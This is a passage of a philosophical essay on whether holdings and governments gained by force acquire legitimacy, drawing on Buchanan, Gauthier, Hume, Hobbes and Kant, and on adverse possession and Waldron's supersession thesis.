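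Respect also depended on how the holder had got the tokens. Players coordinated less well on random gifts than on a colour that someone had earned, even though a player with an earned colour held nothing. The participants seem to have cared about the origin of possession, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to base respect for present holdings on possession alone. The experiment doesn't show how they would have treated Bram, since no player began a round with tokens he had seized. The researchers also acknowledge that their students may have learned to respect possession long before the experiment, though they cite studies in which young children also respect it.

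The tendency to respect possession also seems to depend on how much there is to fight over. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson (2011) had participants control figures in a virtual world, where they could gather food worth real money and fight each other for it. When the food lay in patches, the first player to reach a patch was more likely to win it. When the food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and no such convention appeared. In *Territory in the State of Nature*, players of equal strength kept to more separate territories than the theory predicted, while weaker players facing stronger ones accepted more encroachment than predicted.

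In the hawk-dove game, a thief risks a fight. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) reports an experiment without that risk, in which participants could specialise and trade but could also freely take each other's goods. Property still emerged in some groups, when members saw the gains from trade, persuaded one another that everyone benefits from avoiding theft, and showed by their actions that they would cooperate. When the researchers gave participants private means of protecting their goods, the results were worse on average. Chapman University's *Steal or trade?* (2010) describes a public demonstration in which students were "boldly taking items from each other" while bantering and scolding each other in a chat room.

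These participants had to reach a rule by talking, which is more like making a promise than like what Hume's two rowers do. But people can also arrive at a rule through theft. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* reports an experiment in which participants in five of the six sessions developed a practice of "mutual taking", where partners let each other take goods as a form of exchange. This trade crowded out theft. The researchers' simulated agents at first failed to predict the outcome because they had not been given the option of mutual taking. Once they had it, they behaved as the people did.

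Past insecurity also had lasting effects. In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange in Long-Distance*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson set up three separate villages that had to trade with one another to import a good available only abroad. Participants with a history of unenforced property rights found it harder to build the relationships this trade required. This supports the claim that people plan and cooperate better when they can count on keeping what they have. It supports Bram's case less, because evictions like that of Ana's family teach people that they cannot count on it.

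## Which starting point a bargain over property should use

In the hawk-dove game, any rule that prevents fights raises the average payoff by the same amount, whoever gets the prize. Some theorists think a property rule should also have the agreement of everyone who must follow it, and that Ana will agree only if she, like Bram, gains from it.

If the alternative is a raid every month, Ana gains from almost any rule that ends the raids, even one that leaves Bram with most of her land. But she loses from that same rule if the alternative is a life without raids. A theory that grounds property in mutual advantage therefore has to specify a baseline, the position from which people measure their gains and losses. In bargaining theory, this is called the "no agreement position" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, warns that any unfairness in the baseline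 is likely to carry over into the outcome of the bargaining.

### Buchanan's baseline

In *The Limits of Liberty*, the American economist Buchanan (1975) wanted to show how self-interested and unequal people could come to agree on laws. He writes, "We start from here, from where we are," and not from an idealised world whose people have a different history.

In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan imagines two people who share an island without any law. Each can produce food, guard his store or steal from the other, and each adjusts his efforts to what the other does until neither can do better by changing his behaviour alone. Buchanan's colleague Winston Bush called the resulting division of goods the natural distribution. It is predictable but wasteful, because both people put effort into guarding and raiding that could go into growing food. Both gain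 if they agree to guard and raid less, and in Buchanan's account law begins with this disarmament contract.

The natural distribution can be very unequal, since people differ in how well they produce, defend and steal. In a passage Waldron cites in *The Advantages and Difficulties of the Humean Theory of Property*, Buchanan suggests that people will put more effort into securing the goods they value most, but sees no reason to think those who value a thing most will be the ones able to hold it. Where one side is much stronger, the contract may resemble slavery, with the weak agreeing to produce for the strong in return for something more than bare subsistence.

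In the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, Buchanan turns to people who inherited their laws without ever signing a contract. He holds that we must evaluate the status quo as if people had agreed to it, whatever its history, because no other set of rights exists. He then asks whether people have roughly what they could expect to get if everyone renegotiated. Suppose that A would have 10 and B 2 without a contract, and that disarming leaves them with 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to think that they are equally strong and that each would get about 6 in a new struggle. A may then agree to 13 and 9, because B could easily upset the old terms.

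Buchanan denies that he is defending the status quo, and says that almost everyone would prefer some other arrangement. He objects to imposed changes. Anyone who proposes to take the field from Dov and give it to Eva must explain who has the right to do so and which earlier contract conferred it.

The status quo includes more than possession. Buchanan suggests defining a person's rights as his expectations about how other people will behave, where those people share the expectations. On this definition, Bram has no right to the field the day after he seizes it, and the state should punish him, because the neighbours still regard the field as Ana's. If nobody punishes him and the neighbours come to treat the field as his, the next bargain starts with Bram having a right to it.

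In this theory inheritance weakens a holding, whereas Hume thinks long possession strengthens it. Buchanan expects sons to feel less bound than their fathers by a contract the fathers made. He also distinguishes skills, which a person keeps in any struggle, from land, which he may lose. Bram took the field by force and could perhaps have held it that way, but Dov inherited it and probably couldn't hold it by force. If Dov doubts that the state will keep protecting him, he has more reason than Bram had to offer Eva a settlement.

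### Gauthier's baseline

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier rejected Buchanan's starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) with a story about masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' work, but forcing them to work is expensive, and the slaves suffer. Both sides would gain if the masters gave up force and the slaves went on serving voluntarily in return for better treatment. They agree, and the masters put away their whips. The former slaves then have no reason to keep serving, because only the whips made serving better than refusing.

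Gauthier concludes that people should bargain from what they would have if nobody had taken advantage of anybody else. His proviso, adapted from Locke and Nozick, is that nobody may better his own position through an interaction that worsens someone else's. Lehning explains that the test is how the other person would have fared in one's absence. If Bram did not exist, Ana would still have her crops, so he worsens her position by taking them. If her harvest fails and he keeps his own grain, he has only failed to better her position, which the proviso permits.

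Gauthier uses this to work out what each person brings to the bargain. People have a right to their own bodies and abilities, which nobody else could have used in their absence. Anyone who harms another person by interfering with her work owes her enough to leave her no worse off, though not necessarily the market price. Finally, he accepts ownership of land because people who can count on keeping a plot use it more productively and specialise, so everyone does at least as well as when the land was open to all. He therefore shares the stability argument's main reason for property, but he does not apply it to gains that people made at one another's expense.

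### The same bargain from two baselines

Suppose Ana and Bram would each have 10 if neither raided the other. Bram is the better fighter, and when he raids Ana, he ends up with 14 and she ends up with 2. Raiding and guarding waste the other 4. If they cooperated fully, they would produce 24 together. They split the gain from cooperation equally, as they would under Gauthier's rule for dividing gains in a case this simple.

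| | Bram | Ana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement, with raids | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Bargain from that baseline | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| No agreement, without raids | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Bargain from that baseline | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The two bargains produce the same amount. Bram gets 18 instead of 12 when the bargain starts from the predatory baseline, because Ana in effect pays him 6 a year not to raid her.

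Both prefer this bargain to the raids. But once the raids stop, Bram may sell his weapons, and his men may find other work. Ana then gets 6 if she stays in the bargain and 10 if she farms alone, so she has good reason to leave or demand new terms. The bargain that gives them 12 each avoids this problem, because either would drop to 10 by leaving. Someone who cares only about stability, and not about how Bram got his advantage, therefore has a reason to reject the status quo as a baseline.

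This argument works only if Bram loses his power to threaten. If he can start raiding again at no cost, Ana's alternative to the bargain is still 2, and she will keep paying. If rearming would cost him 20, he would need five years to recover the cost, because raiding would bring him 4 a year more than farming alone. Ana can then stop paying if she doubts that he would rearm. Gauthier accepts that unfair arrangements can persist where ideology, history or superior technology sustains them.

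The fair bargain also has a weakness, since Bram has no reason to enter it. He gets 14 by raiding and would get only 12 by cooperating on equal terms. He will disarm only for more than 14, and once he has disarmed, Ana will stay only for at least 10. Cooperation produces 24, which is too little to meet both conditions. If it produced 30, an equal split would give them 15 each, which Bram would prefer to raiding and Ana to farming alone. Conquest can therefore lead to a lasting bargain that both sides accept, but only if cooperation produces enough to give the conqueror more than he gets by raiding and the conquered at least what they would get on their own.

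### Buchanan's replies

Buchanan could accept this arithmetic, because his own theory predicts that terms will change as the parties' relative strength changes. If Bram loses his advantage, the natural distribution moves towards 10 each, and he should expect to renegotiate, as A does when he accepts 13 instead of 15. Buchanan can also explain why Ana keeps paying in the meantime. In a group of two, either person can return both to anarchy, and that threat keeps them to the agreement. In a large society the state enforces the terms, and as long as Bram trusts it to do so, he will not accept less than 18.

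But Buchanan also thinks that enforcement gets harder as people's holdings diverge from what they could expect in a new settlement, and that a democratic government may eventually find it impossible. Bram's 18 is therefore secure only while he stays strong or the state stays determined to enforce his claim. People who want to plan for their grandchildren would have much less security than they would expect from the stability argument.

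Buchanan's more important reply is that a non-coercive baseline brings in a moral standard that the contract was meant to supply. He gave this argument in *Constitutional Contract*, eleven years before Gauthier's book. Self-interest does not single out the position in which each person keeps what he produces, and someone who does better by stealing will not agree to it unless the producers also give him something. In the example, Bram would want at least 4 of Ana's 10 before he stopped raiding. Demanding that he stop without payment assumes that he had no right to raid, but a contract theory is supposed to explain where such rights come from. Buchanan does not deny that people may have scruples about theft, but he thinks that relying on them adds something to the theory.

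Gauthier openly treats rights as the starting point for agreement, not its outcome. Lehning finds this odd in a theory of morals by agreement, and suggests that people should first agree on their rights and then on how to divide the gains. But the first agreement raises the same problem, because the parties would also need to know what happens if they fail to reach it.

In Gauthier's second argument, an ideal chooser who does not know which member of society she is would forbid anyone to gain at another's expense. John Rawls also has people choose principles without knowing who they are, but he thinks it makes no sense to ask what people would have had outside society. Ignorance of one's identity is therefore not enough to establish Gauthier's baseline. Koons (1994) criticises the baseline on different grounds, since he sees defining fairness as essentially a coordination problem. If he is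 right, more than one baseline might work as long as everyone uses the same one, as with Sugden's two drivers.

Buchanan's own theory may allow a compromise. According to *Exchanges with and without the sword*, which examines his treatment of slavery, he could have added a right of exit to distinguish exchanges people make under threat from those they make freely. If Ana can leave without being raided, her alternative is 10, and the terms become 12 each. A right of exit thus has the same effect as Gauthier's proviso, but it too needs a justification.

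Buchanan's reply succeeds against the claim that self-interest alone leads to a fair baseline, but it is much less help in defending Bram's holding. Using the status quo baseline to predict what Ana will put up with requires no moral assumptions. But anyone who tells her that she *ought* to keep paying after Bram has sold his weapons is also relying on a moral standard, that agreements made under threat are binding.

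Both baselines are also hard to apply to old holdings. Gauthier needs to know what people would have had if nobody had used force, and after sixty years and a new house this is largely guesswork. Buchanan starts from what exists, but he tests it against the outcome of a struggle that never takes place, and he concedes that nobody can observe this natural distribution once people live under law. A judge who compared Dov's and Eva's prospects in anarchy would also be guessing, and those prospects have little bearing on who should have the field.

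### Creatures too weak to resist

Ana gets something in either bargain partly because Bram gains by dealing with her. In the *Enquiry*'s section *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a group with no bargaining power, rational creatures who live among us but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing, and would keep their possessions only by our permission. He argues that rules of property would be useless, since we would suffer no inconvenience from ignoring them.

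Readers disagree about whether Hume's justice excludes the powerless. Hume seems to say so plainly, but his real examples complicate the matter. He says their superiority tempted Europeans to *imagine* themselves in this position towards the Indians, which suggests they were mistaken. He says men in many nations reduce women to a similar slavery, but women can commonly break men's hold and share in the rights of society. Only animals clearly fit his description. This reading makes Hume less harsh about actual people, but it leaves his principle intact. Under that principle, Indians and women have claims in justice because they turn out to have some power, and a group with none would still have no claim.

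A better defence would question the word "useless". Property rules would be useful to the weak creatures, who could store food without fear of losing it. Hume can call the rules useless only by counting the interests of the strong alone, which fits poorly with his view that we approve of justice out of sympathy with everyone injustice harms. If that sympathy extends to the weak creatures, it gives us the same reason to condemn taking their things as to condemn any other theft. Hume could answer that sympathy supports treating the weak gently, but that property begins in a convention, and the strong have no interest in forming one with creatures who cannot hurt them.

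Cruise, in *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*, reads Hume's obligations of justice as reciprocal, so that each person must keep the rules if and only if the other participants do. He contrasts this with the duty to save a drowning child, which need not depend on any convention. Hume's duty of gentleness seems to be of the same kind. Reciprocity would not exclude the weak, since they can leave our belongings alone, but they lose out because they cannot retaliate when we take theirs. The strong can therefore take from the weak openly, where the sensible knave must act in secret, without endangering the convention among themselves.

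Weak individuals are usually safer than this suggests. An infant cannot resent a theft, but her parents can, and a general rule against stealing is easier to keep than one with an exception for infants. The exclusion is most dangerous when a whole group is weak and has no allies, as a conquered people may be, or as humans might be in a world with much more capable AI systems.

Gauthier's baseline does not remove the danger. His proviso would forbid the strong from worsening the position of the weak, but he argues that people should accept it because it makes mutually beneficial cooperation possible. That argument gives the strong no reason to accept the proviso where they expect no benefit from cooperating, and Gauthier places animals outside a morality of mutual advantage.

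The stability argument has the same problem because of its first premise, that people who cannot tell what belongs to whom will fight and will not plan. People who cannot fight do not threaten the peace, so the only remaining concern is that they will not plan. They will hesitate to plant a crop that someone may seize, but this matters to the strong only if the strong expect a share of the harvest.

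## Governments founded on conquest and usurpation

Most governments got their power much as Bram got the field, by force or by inheriting what someone else had taken by force. Their subjects cannot take the matter to an impartial court, because the new rulers appoint the judges. Writers who think subjects should obey anyway are defending de facto authority, which rests on actual control rather than on a lawful or just origin. English pamphleteers of the 1640s and 1650s, Hume and Immanuel Kant all defended it, but for such different reasons that these writers sometimes give a subject opposite advice.

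### An oath to the republic

In January 1649 the winners of the English civil war tried and executed King Charles I, and they soon abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords. Skinner's 1972 essay *Conquest and consent* calls this outcome far more radical than most moderates in the Presbyterian party had wanted, although that party had opposed the king. The new government needed some assurance that people would obey it, so in January 1650 it required every man over eighteen to promise to be "true and faithful to the Commonwealth of England, as it is now Established", with no king or House of Lords. *The Idea of Conquest in Early Modern British Political Discourse* (Pollex, 2018) traces the pamphlet war over this promise, known as the Engagement.

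In *The Lawfulnesse of Obeying the Present Government* (1649), Francis Rous, a member of Parliament, argued that even people who thought the change of government unlawful could lawfully obey the new one. St Paul told the Christians in Rome to obey "the powers that are" when the emperor was Claudius or Nero, both of whom owed the throne to soldiers. After Caligula's death, a soldier found Claudius hiding and hailed him emperor against the wishes of the Senate. If Christians had to obey Claudius, Rous reasoned, a bad title was no excuse for disobedience. He also pointed out that five English kings in a row, starting with William the Conqueror, had no title by descent, and that Henry VII's army crowned him on the battlefield, yet English judges still applied his laws.

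Rous also compared the country to a ship. If the master's mate throws the master overboard and lets nobody else steer, sailors who refuse his sensible orders will sink along with him. Ordinary people cannot judge between rival titles, he added, but "they see who doth visibly and actually exercise power and authority". Possession has the same practical advantage over documents in the case of Dov's house. The sailors have good reason to follow orders until they reach port, but much less reason to promise the mate lasting loyalty, which is closer to what the Engagement asked for.

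Anthony Ascham, who had tutored the king's son James, told subjects they could obey the new power, whatever its title, if it controlled them and their means of living. He borrowed from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius the idea that a nation in civil war counts, for the time being, as two nations, which let him treat Parliament as the winner of an ordinary war rather than a rebel. He also called its success a victory rather than a conquest, because in his usage a conquest abolishes a country's laws and every private man's estate, while a victory only replaces the rulers. Property owners could therefore accept the republic without fear of losing their land.

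Rous and Ascham held that people may obey a ruler who has no right to rule. Marchamont Nedham, a journalist who wrote for both sides at different times, went further. He argued that people must obey, and that winning a civil war gives the winner the right to rule, because "the Sword creates a Title for him, or those that bear it". On his account the republic was as lawful as if the whole people had consented to it.

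### What the critics would concede

Edward Gee, a Presbyterian who had supported Parliament during the war, replied that if violent occupation made a right, anyone with a large enough army could lawfully invade any kingdom. This is the general worry that protecting takings encourages them, and it is a stronger objection to Nedham than to Rous, who gives the usurper no right at all. When some royalists claimed in 1642 that the king ruled by right of conquest, the parliamentarian William Bridge had similarly warned that a man with a longer sword would then have as good a claim to the crown.

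Other critics accepted limited submission to a usurping government. A 1649 reply to Ascham, excerpted in Reformed Books Online's *On the Ethics of being under Usurped Powers*, allowed paying taxes and submitting to the government's force, but not acknowledging its authority or giving it any voluntary help. *A Briefe Resolution*, an anonymous tract, allowed temporary submission but forbade any oath that might harm the rightful heir's future claim.

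These critics accept nearly everything the stability argument can establish, since people who pay their taxes and stay at home do not disturb the peace. A supporter of the Engagement could answer that such people will change sides as soon as the heir lands with an army, so lasting peace requires a commitment. That is a fair point about a republic with a claimant waiting abroad, but it is weaker where no rival exists.

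Many Englishmen had a more immediate difficulty, because they had already sworn allegiance to the king, his heirs and his successors. Vallance (2001), in *Oaths, Casuistry, and Equivocation*, argues that the controversy was mainly about whether people could lawfully take apparently contradictory oaths, and that Skinner and other historians had concentrated too much on the duty to obey whoever holds power. Rous tried to solve the problem with the word "successors". He observed that everyone calls Henry VII the successor of Richard III, although Henry was not his heir, and argued that the old oath therefore already bound people to whoever actually came next. This reading is ingenious, but it makes an oath of loyalty to a royal family require obedience to whoever overthrows it.

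### Hobbes on protection and obedience

Hobbes (1651) says in *A Review, and Conclusion*, the closing pages of *Leviathan*, that he wrote the book to show people "the mutuall Relation between Protection and Obedience". Subjects owe obedience to the power that protects them, and they may look for protection elsewhere when it can no longer protect them. An ordinary subject may submit to a conqueror once the conqueror's garrisons control what he lives on. A soldier of the old ruler has to wait until that ruler can no longer keep an army in the field or feed him. Hobbes denies that submission helps the enemy, because a farmer who submits gives up only part of his estate in taxes, while the same enemy would take all of it if he refused.

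So far this resembles Ascham, but Hobbes insists that victory alone does not give the victor a right to rule. A prisoner in chains is "Overcome, but not Conquered", and he may escape if he can. He becomes a subject only when he promises to obey in return for his life and liberty. Pollex therefore reads these pages as a correction of Ascham and Nedham, who had both borrowed from Hobbes.

Historians disagree about how close Hobbes was to the pamphleteers. Skinner presented *Leviathan* as a contribution to the debate about de facto powers that endorsed their defenders, but he later conceded that its basic premises were closer to those of some of the defenders' opponents. Pollex adds that Hobbes had worked out the main ideas in books he wrote in 1640 and 1642, before the republic existed. Noel Malcolm, who edited *Leviathan*, finds few close links between its text and the pamphlets, and suspects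 that any echo of them was largely verbal.

The disagreement makes little difference to what most subjects should do. Hobbes allows the promise to be tacit, and he holds that anyone who lives openly under a conqueror's protection has made it. Requiring consent therefore matters in practice only for prisoners, people in hiding and soldiers of the old army. It still changes the reason for obeying, because Hobbes's subject is keeping a promise and would owe obedience even if the country might be more peaceful under someone else.

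People make that promise to avoid being killed, and Hobbes says it binds them anyway. If fear cancelled promises, he argues, nobody in any state would have to obey, because people who set up a government by agreement also act from fear, in their case of one another. Luban (2024), in *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, argues that this view of coercion withstands the most common objections and is politically better than the alternatives that Hobbes's critics left us. But a conqueror creates the threat in order to get the promise, whereas neighbours who agree on a ruler are escaping a danger that none of them created for that purpose. Locke's householder, who signs away his estate at dagger point, owes the robber nothing because the robber made the threat.

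Sagar, in *The State Without Sovereignty*, describes another weakness in Hobbes's account. Hobbes wanted to keep private judgement out of politics because he thought it caused endless quarrels. But when rebels are winning, each subject has to judge for himself whether the old ruler can still protect him, which brings private judgement back when it is most dangerous.

Hobbes also advises rulers not to justify the wars that brought them to power, because doing so justifies every later rebellion that succeeds. If the right of English kings depended on the justice of William the Conqueror's cause, he says, perhaps nobody would owe them obedience. He thinks hardly any state began in a way that an honest person could defend.

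### Hume on time

Hume agrees with Hobbes about how governments begin but denies that subjects must obey because they have promised to. In *Of the Original Contract*, he says that almost all governments on record began in usurpation or conquest. He compares a subject who has supposedly consented by staying in the country to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who must "leap into the ocean, and perish" if he wants to leave. A peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is not much freer to go. Even in the Revolution of 1688, when William of Orange replaced James II, a majority of seven hundred men decided the change for nearly ten million. Hume also thinks people accept a prince because they believe long possession has already given him a title, so defenders of consent are wrong to treat that acceptance as the source of the title.

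Hume explains where that belief comes from in *Of the objects of allegiance*, the matching section of the *Treatise*. Kings and republics alike begin with doubtful titles, and "Time alone gives solidity to their right". Everyone has an interest in there being some government, which disposes people to obey, and custom then attaches that disposition to the rulers they are used to. Although a man feels that a horse is his after a very short time, a century is hardly enough to remove all doubts about a new regime.

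Hume also thought that time could strengthen a ruler's title retroactively. William's title was open to dispute when he took it, but three later monarchs made it secure by ruling on the same title. Julius Caesar and Sulla had the same sort of title, but people regard Caesar as the first Roman emperor and Sulla as a usurper because Caesar's successors kept the throne. In the same way, a village that had long accepted Dov as the owner of his field might come to think better of Bram.

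Some scholars object that Hume's account explains why people feel obliged to obey but not whether they are. Sagar thinks this objection misreads Hume, who was trying to change what people expect from a philosophical account of obligation. Hume says that denying all right to rulers in present possession would shock the common sense of mankind. But people can be wrong to think they owe a conqueror obedience, and Hume's view gives little basis for saying so unless the ruler becomes a tyrant.

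### Why not treat goods the same way?

Hume rejects the rule that present possession gives title to private property once society exists, because it would reward every theft. He keeps the rule for governments. Where no form of government has been established by long possession, whoever holds power now has a right to it. Most Roman emperors had no other title, he says, so we must either accept the right of the stronger in such cases or conclude that the known world had no government for centuries. Present possession does not override long possession and established law, though it can decide between titles that are otherwise about equal.

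Hume admits that the objection about rewarding violence seems to apply to rulers too, but he thinks there is a contrary interest in avoiding changes of possession. Such changes may be easy in private affairs, but in public ones they are "unavoidably attended with bloodshed and confusion".

That is plausible for a single field. A bailiff can put Eva back in possession in an afternoon, and if Dov resists he faces the whole state, whereas people who want to remove a government must usually defeat its army. But Eva's case is easy because a much stronger party will enforce the judgment. Between two armed clans with no court above them, returning a pasture may be as bloody as deposing a prince. The number of holdings also matters. If a conqueror gave a third of the country's farms to his soldiers, taking them all back could start a war, even though each farm is a private holding.

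Changes of ruler are not always bloody, since presidents who lose elections usually leave office peacefully. Hume can answer that an election replaces officeholders under a settled constitution, and that his rule protects the constitution. But his rule also has to cover usurpers, and the Roman emperors are an awkward example for him. Legions in different provinces backed different men, and only war settled which of them would rule. An emperor's only title was present possession, and it did not keep the peace. In the hawk-dove game, people defer to possessors only if the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize, a condition that is harder to meet when the prize is an empire.

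The premise about bloodshed also leaves out the size of the original wrong. A usurper may wrong everyone in the country, while Bram the farmer wronged one family, so the case for undoing the wrong grows along with the harm done by undoing it. Hume allows for this when he permits resistance to grievous tyranny.

Hume's own theory contains a better defence of the asymmetry. He thinks government was invented to benefit the people who live under it. Ana's family lost a field that was theirs to use as they liked, but a deposed king has lost an office that existed for other people's sake. If the new ruler does the job about as well, few subjects have a reason to fight for the old one.

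The two rules are also hard to apply separately. Suppose Bram seizes the village as well as the field, then decrees that the field is his. Villagers who follow Hume's rule for governments will obey the decree, so Hume's rule for goods, which required Bram to give the field back, no longer protects anyone. The villagers can still call the decree unjust, and repeal it when Bram's government falls.

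### Kant on obedience after a revolution

Kant, in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), reaches a similar conclusion by asking what people need in order to have rights against each other, without appealing to peace or prosperity. Without public law or a judge, each person acts on his own view of what is right. Even if everyone is decent and nobody fights, one person's claim to a field has no more authority than another's, and whatever people hold is theirs only provisionally. They therefore have a duty to enter what Kant calls a rightful condition, in which common laws and courts settle such claims.

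Kant thinks this rules out any right to revolt. He regards a legal right of resistance as a contradiction, because the highest legislation would have to contain a provision that it is not the highest. In his view, rebels who overthrow a government, however bad, also destroy for a time the only condition in which anyone has secure rights.

Once a revolution succeeds, however, Kant holds that subjects must obey the new government as good citizens, although it began in wrong. The new government now maintains the rightful condition, and subjects who resisted it would commit the same wrong as the rebels. He calls it futile to search for records of how a state began, and culpable to do so in order to change its constitution by force. He takes the saying that all authority comes from God, which Rous had taken from St Paul, to mean that people should obey the existing legislature whatever its origin,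 and not as a historical claim.

The practical differences between Hobbes, Hume and Kant appear in cases like these, in which a usurper has driven out an old royal house:

| Must subjects obey the usurper? | Hobbes | Hume | Kant |
|---|---|---|---|
| He holds the capital, but the king's army is still fighting | Civilians there may submit, the king's soldiers may not | No, since the old house has long possession | No, since the revolution has not yet succeeded |
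| After ten years the king could return without bloodshed | Yes, if they have submitted and he protects them | Hume's main reason for obeying has gone | Yes |
| He becomes a cruel tyrant | Yes, while he still protects them | No, if the tyranny is grievous | Yes, unless he orders them to act immorally |

Kant's answer in the last row is hard to accept, and it depends on the tyrant still maintaining a rightful condition. Some of Kant's readers argue that a regime that murders its own subjects has no real public law, so his argument for obedience does not apply to it.

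A more general objection is that a successful rebel gains the power that a failed one is punished for seeking. Two officers might lead identical risings in neighbouring countries, and the weather on the day might decide which one succeeds. On Kant's view, a court acts rightly in hanging the officer who fails, but everyone must obey the one who succeeds, including judges who would have hanged him a week earlier.

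Kant knew that outcomes affect how we judge revolts. In his essay on theory and practice (1793), he remarks that if the risings that gave the Swiss, the Dutch and the British their constitutions had failed, readers would regard the execution of their leaders as the just punishment of political criminals. He can say that success does not make the second officer's revolt right, and that subjects owe him obedience for the sake of having law at all. This answers the charge that his theory clears the rebel of wrongdoing, but the rebel still keeps the country. The theory also gives no test for when a revolution has succeeded, though the same act can be loyal service before that date and treason after it.

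Kant still forbids the new government to punish the deposed ruler for the way he ruled. If the ruler would rather try to win back his throne from abroad than live quietly as a citizen, nobody can dispute his right to try, because the revolt against him was unjust. Two years earlier, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant had said that a deposed ruler must not attempt this. In the later version, the ruler's claim survives the revolution, but none of his former subjects may help him enforce it, whereas Eva can take her claim to court.

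## What the passage of time changes

Eva asks for the field back sixty years after Bram drove Ana's family off it. If the whole village had fallen asleep on the evening of the eviction and woken sixty years later, with Bram still in the field, the family still at the gate and everyone's memory fresh, nobody would think that Bram had a better claim than before. If Dov has a better claim than Bram did, the reason must be something that happened during those years.

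Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, says he knows of no argument that relies on the passage of time alone. Even the arguments for prescription, or title by long possession, rely on changes that usually come with time. Several of these could matter to the field:

- Evidence disappears, and the claimant's is not always the first to go. Eva still has her documents. But if some other family had sold its land in year 5, and the buyer's receipt had since burned, an old deed would make a false claim look sound.
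- New attachments form. Dov has lived with the field all his life, while Bram had only just arrived.
- Old attachments fade. Ana worked the field every day, and Eva has never had it.
- Holders invest. Dov cannot take his house with him.
- Owners stay silent, and holders take the silence for consent. This counts for much less if Ana's family kept quiet because they were afraid of Bram.

### Title by long possession

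Lawmakers usually set a fixed number of years so that judges don't have to weigh these changes individually. Early Roman law gave title to land after two years, but only if the holder had acquired it honestly and nobody had taken it by force. The second condition protected the victim even against an honest buyer, so Cleo would not have become the owner. French law today sets the period at thirty years, or ten for a buyer who acted in good faith under what looked like a valid sale, so Cleo would have become the owner in year 18.

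Common-law countries reach a similar result through adverse possession, which works as a time limit on lawsuits. An owner who does not sue in time loses title if the occupier has held the land openly, continuously and without permission. The traditional English period is twelve years, and most American states set theirs between five and twenty. Successive holders can add their years together. Under a twelve-year rule, Ana's family would have lost the field in year 12, after eight years of possession by Bram and four by Cleo.

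Under English law, and in most American states, an occupier can acquire land whether or not he thought it was his. In *J A Pye (Oxford) Ltd v Graham*, Pye, a property company, owned more than twenty hectares of farmland in Berkshire and let a neighbouring family, the Grahams, graze it until the end of 1983. Pye then refused to renew the agreement because it hoped to get planning permission for the land. The Grahams went on farming it, knowing that it belonged to Pye, and the company did not sue until the late 1990s. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, held that Pye had lost the land. The Grahams would have paid for the grazing if Pye had asked them to, but the judges thought this made no difference, since the only intention an occupier needs is to possess the land.

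Pye took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Human Rights, which found in the company's favour in 2005 by four votes to three. The court's Grand Chamber reversed this in 2007 by ten votes to seven. The land register had named Pye as the owner throughout, so lost evidence played no part in the dispute. The company lost its land because it did not assert its claim in time, and unlike Ana's family it had no reason to be afraid of suing.

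By then Parliament had changed the rule for registered land. Under the Land Registration Act 2002 an occupier can apply for title after ten years, but the registry must tell the owner. An owner who objects normally keeps the land, with a few exceptions, such as when a neighbour was reasonably mistaken about a boundary. The owner still has to act on the objection, because an occupier who remains for two more years can apply again and will usually succeed. Owners can therefore lose their land by staying silent only after they have been warned. Ana's family would have done better under this rule if they had dared to object.

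### Katz's paradox

The old English rule allows someone who knows he is occupying another person's land to become its owner by occupying it for 12 years. If holding the land is still wrong after 11 years, it seems odd that another year of the same wrong should make it right. The Canadian legal scholar Larissa Katz examined this puzzle in *The Moral Paradox of Adverse Possession* (2010).

Katz compares the squatter with the leader of a bloodless coup, and thinks the comparison with a thief is misleading. An owner has the authority to decide what happens to a piece of land. When the owner stops deciding and a squatter starts, the law recognises the squatter for much the same reason it recognises a government that has taken power, which is to ensure that someone is in charge. On this view it doesn't matter whether the squatter deserves the land or uses it well.

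The comparison fits the Grahams better than it fits Bram. Pye had left other people to run its land for years, whereas Ana's family were running their field when Bram threw them off. Common-law time limits generally run against owners in both situations, so the law covers more cases than Katz's reason for it supports.

It is also unclear why the need for someone in charge should lead to a transfer of title. If Pye had come back in year 13, the land would again have had an owner making decisions about it. Katz could reply that a squatter whom the owner may evict at any moment can't decide anything that takes years to carry out, such as planting an orchard. But this is the stability argument's point about planning, which protects knowing and honest squatters equally.

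### Waldron's waterholes

Prescription changes who has the legal title, while Waldron's supersession thesis concerns justice. He developed it with his own country in mind. His ancestors settled in the South Island of New Zealand, where the British Crown had bought 34 million acres from the Māori tribe Ngāi Tahu for just over £14,750, leaving the tribe with 35,000 acres. A tribunal later found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. Waldron accepts that there was serious injustice, and asks whether this makes the present distribution of the land unjust.

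In "Superseding Historic Injustice", Jeremy Waldron imagines several groups living on a large plain, each with its own waterhole. There are enough waterholes for everyone, so each group may keep the others away from its own. One day, purely out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and insists on sharing it, while still keeping G away from F's. This is unjust, and F should leave. Then all the waterholes in the east of the plain dry up except G's. F's people now need its water to live, so they are entitled to share it, even though it was unjust for them to do so before.

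Waldron thinks only someone who believed circumstances never affect ownership could deny that this is possible. G was entitled to keep others out because those others had water of their own. If a drought at the beginning would have made it wrong to exclude thirsty neighbours, a later drought can make it wrong too.

In a harder version, the raid helps to create the need. F's people have settled near G's waterhole, and when their own waterhole dries up, they are too far from the western ones to reach them alive. Even if the adults brought this on themselves, their infant children did not, and many of those children would die on the journey. Waldron concludes that an injustice can produce some of the facts that later supersede it.

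F gets the share of the water that innocent neighbours in the same need would get, so the share is not a reward for the raid. Even if F had never attacked anyone, G would have to let F's people in when the other waterholes failed. Unlike someone who gains title by prescription, F does not gain the right to shut G out.

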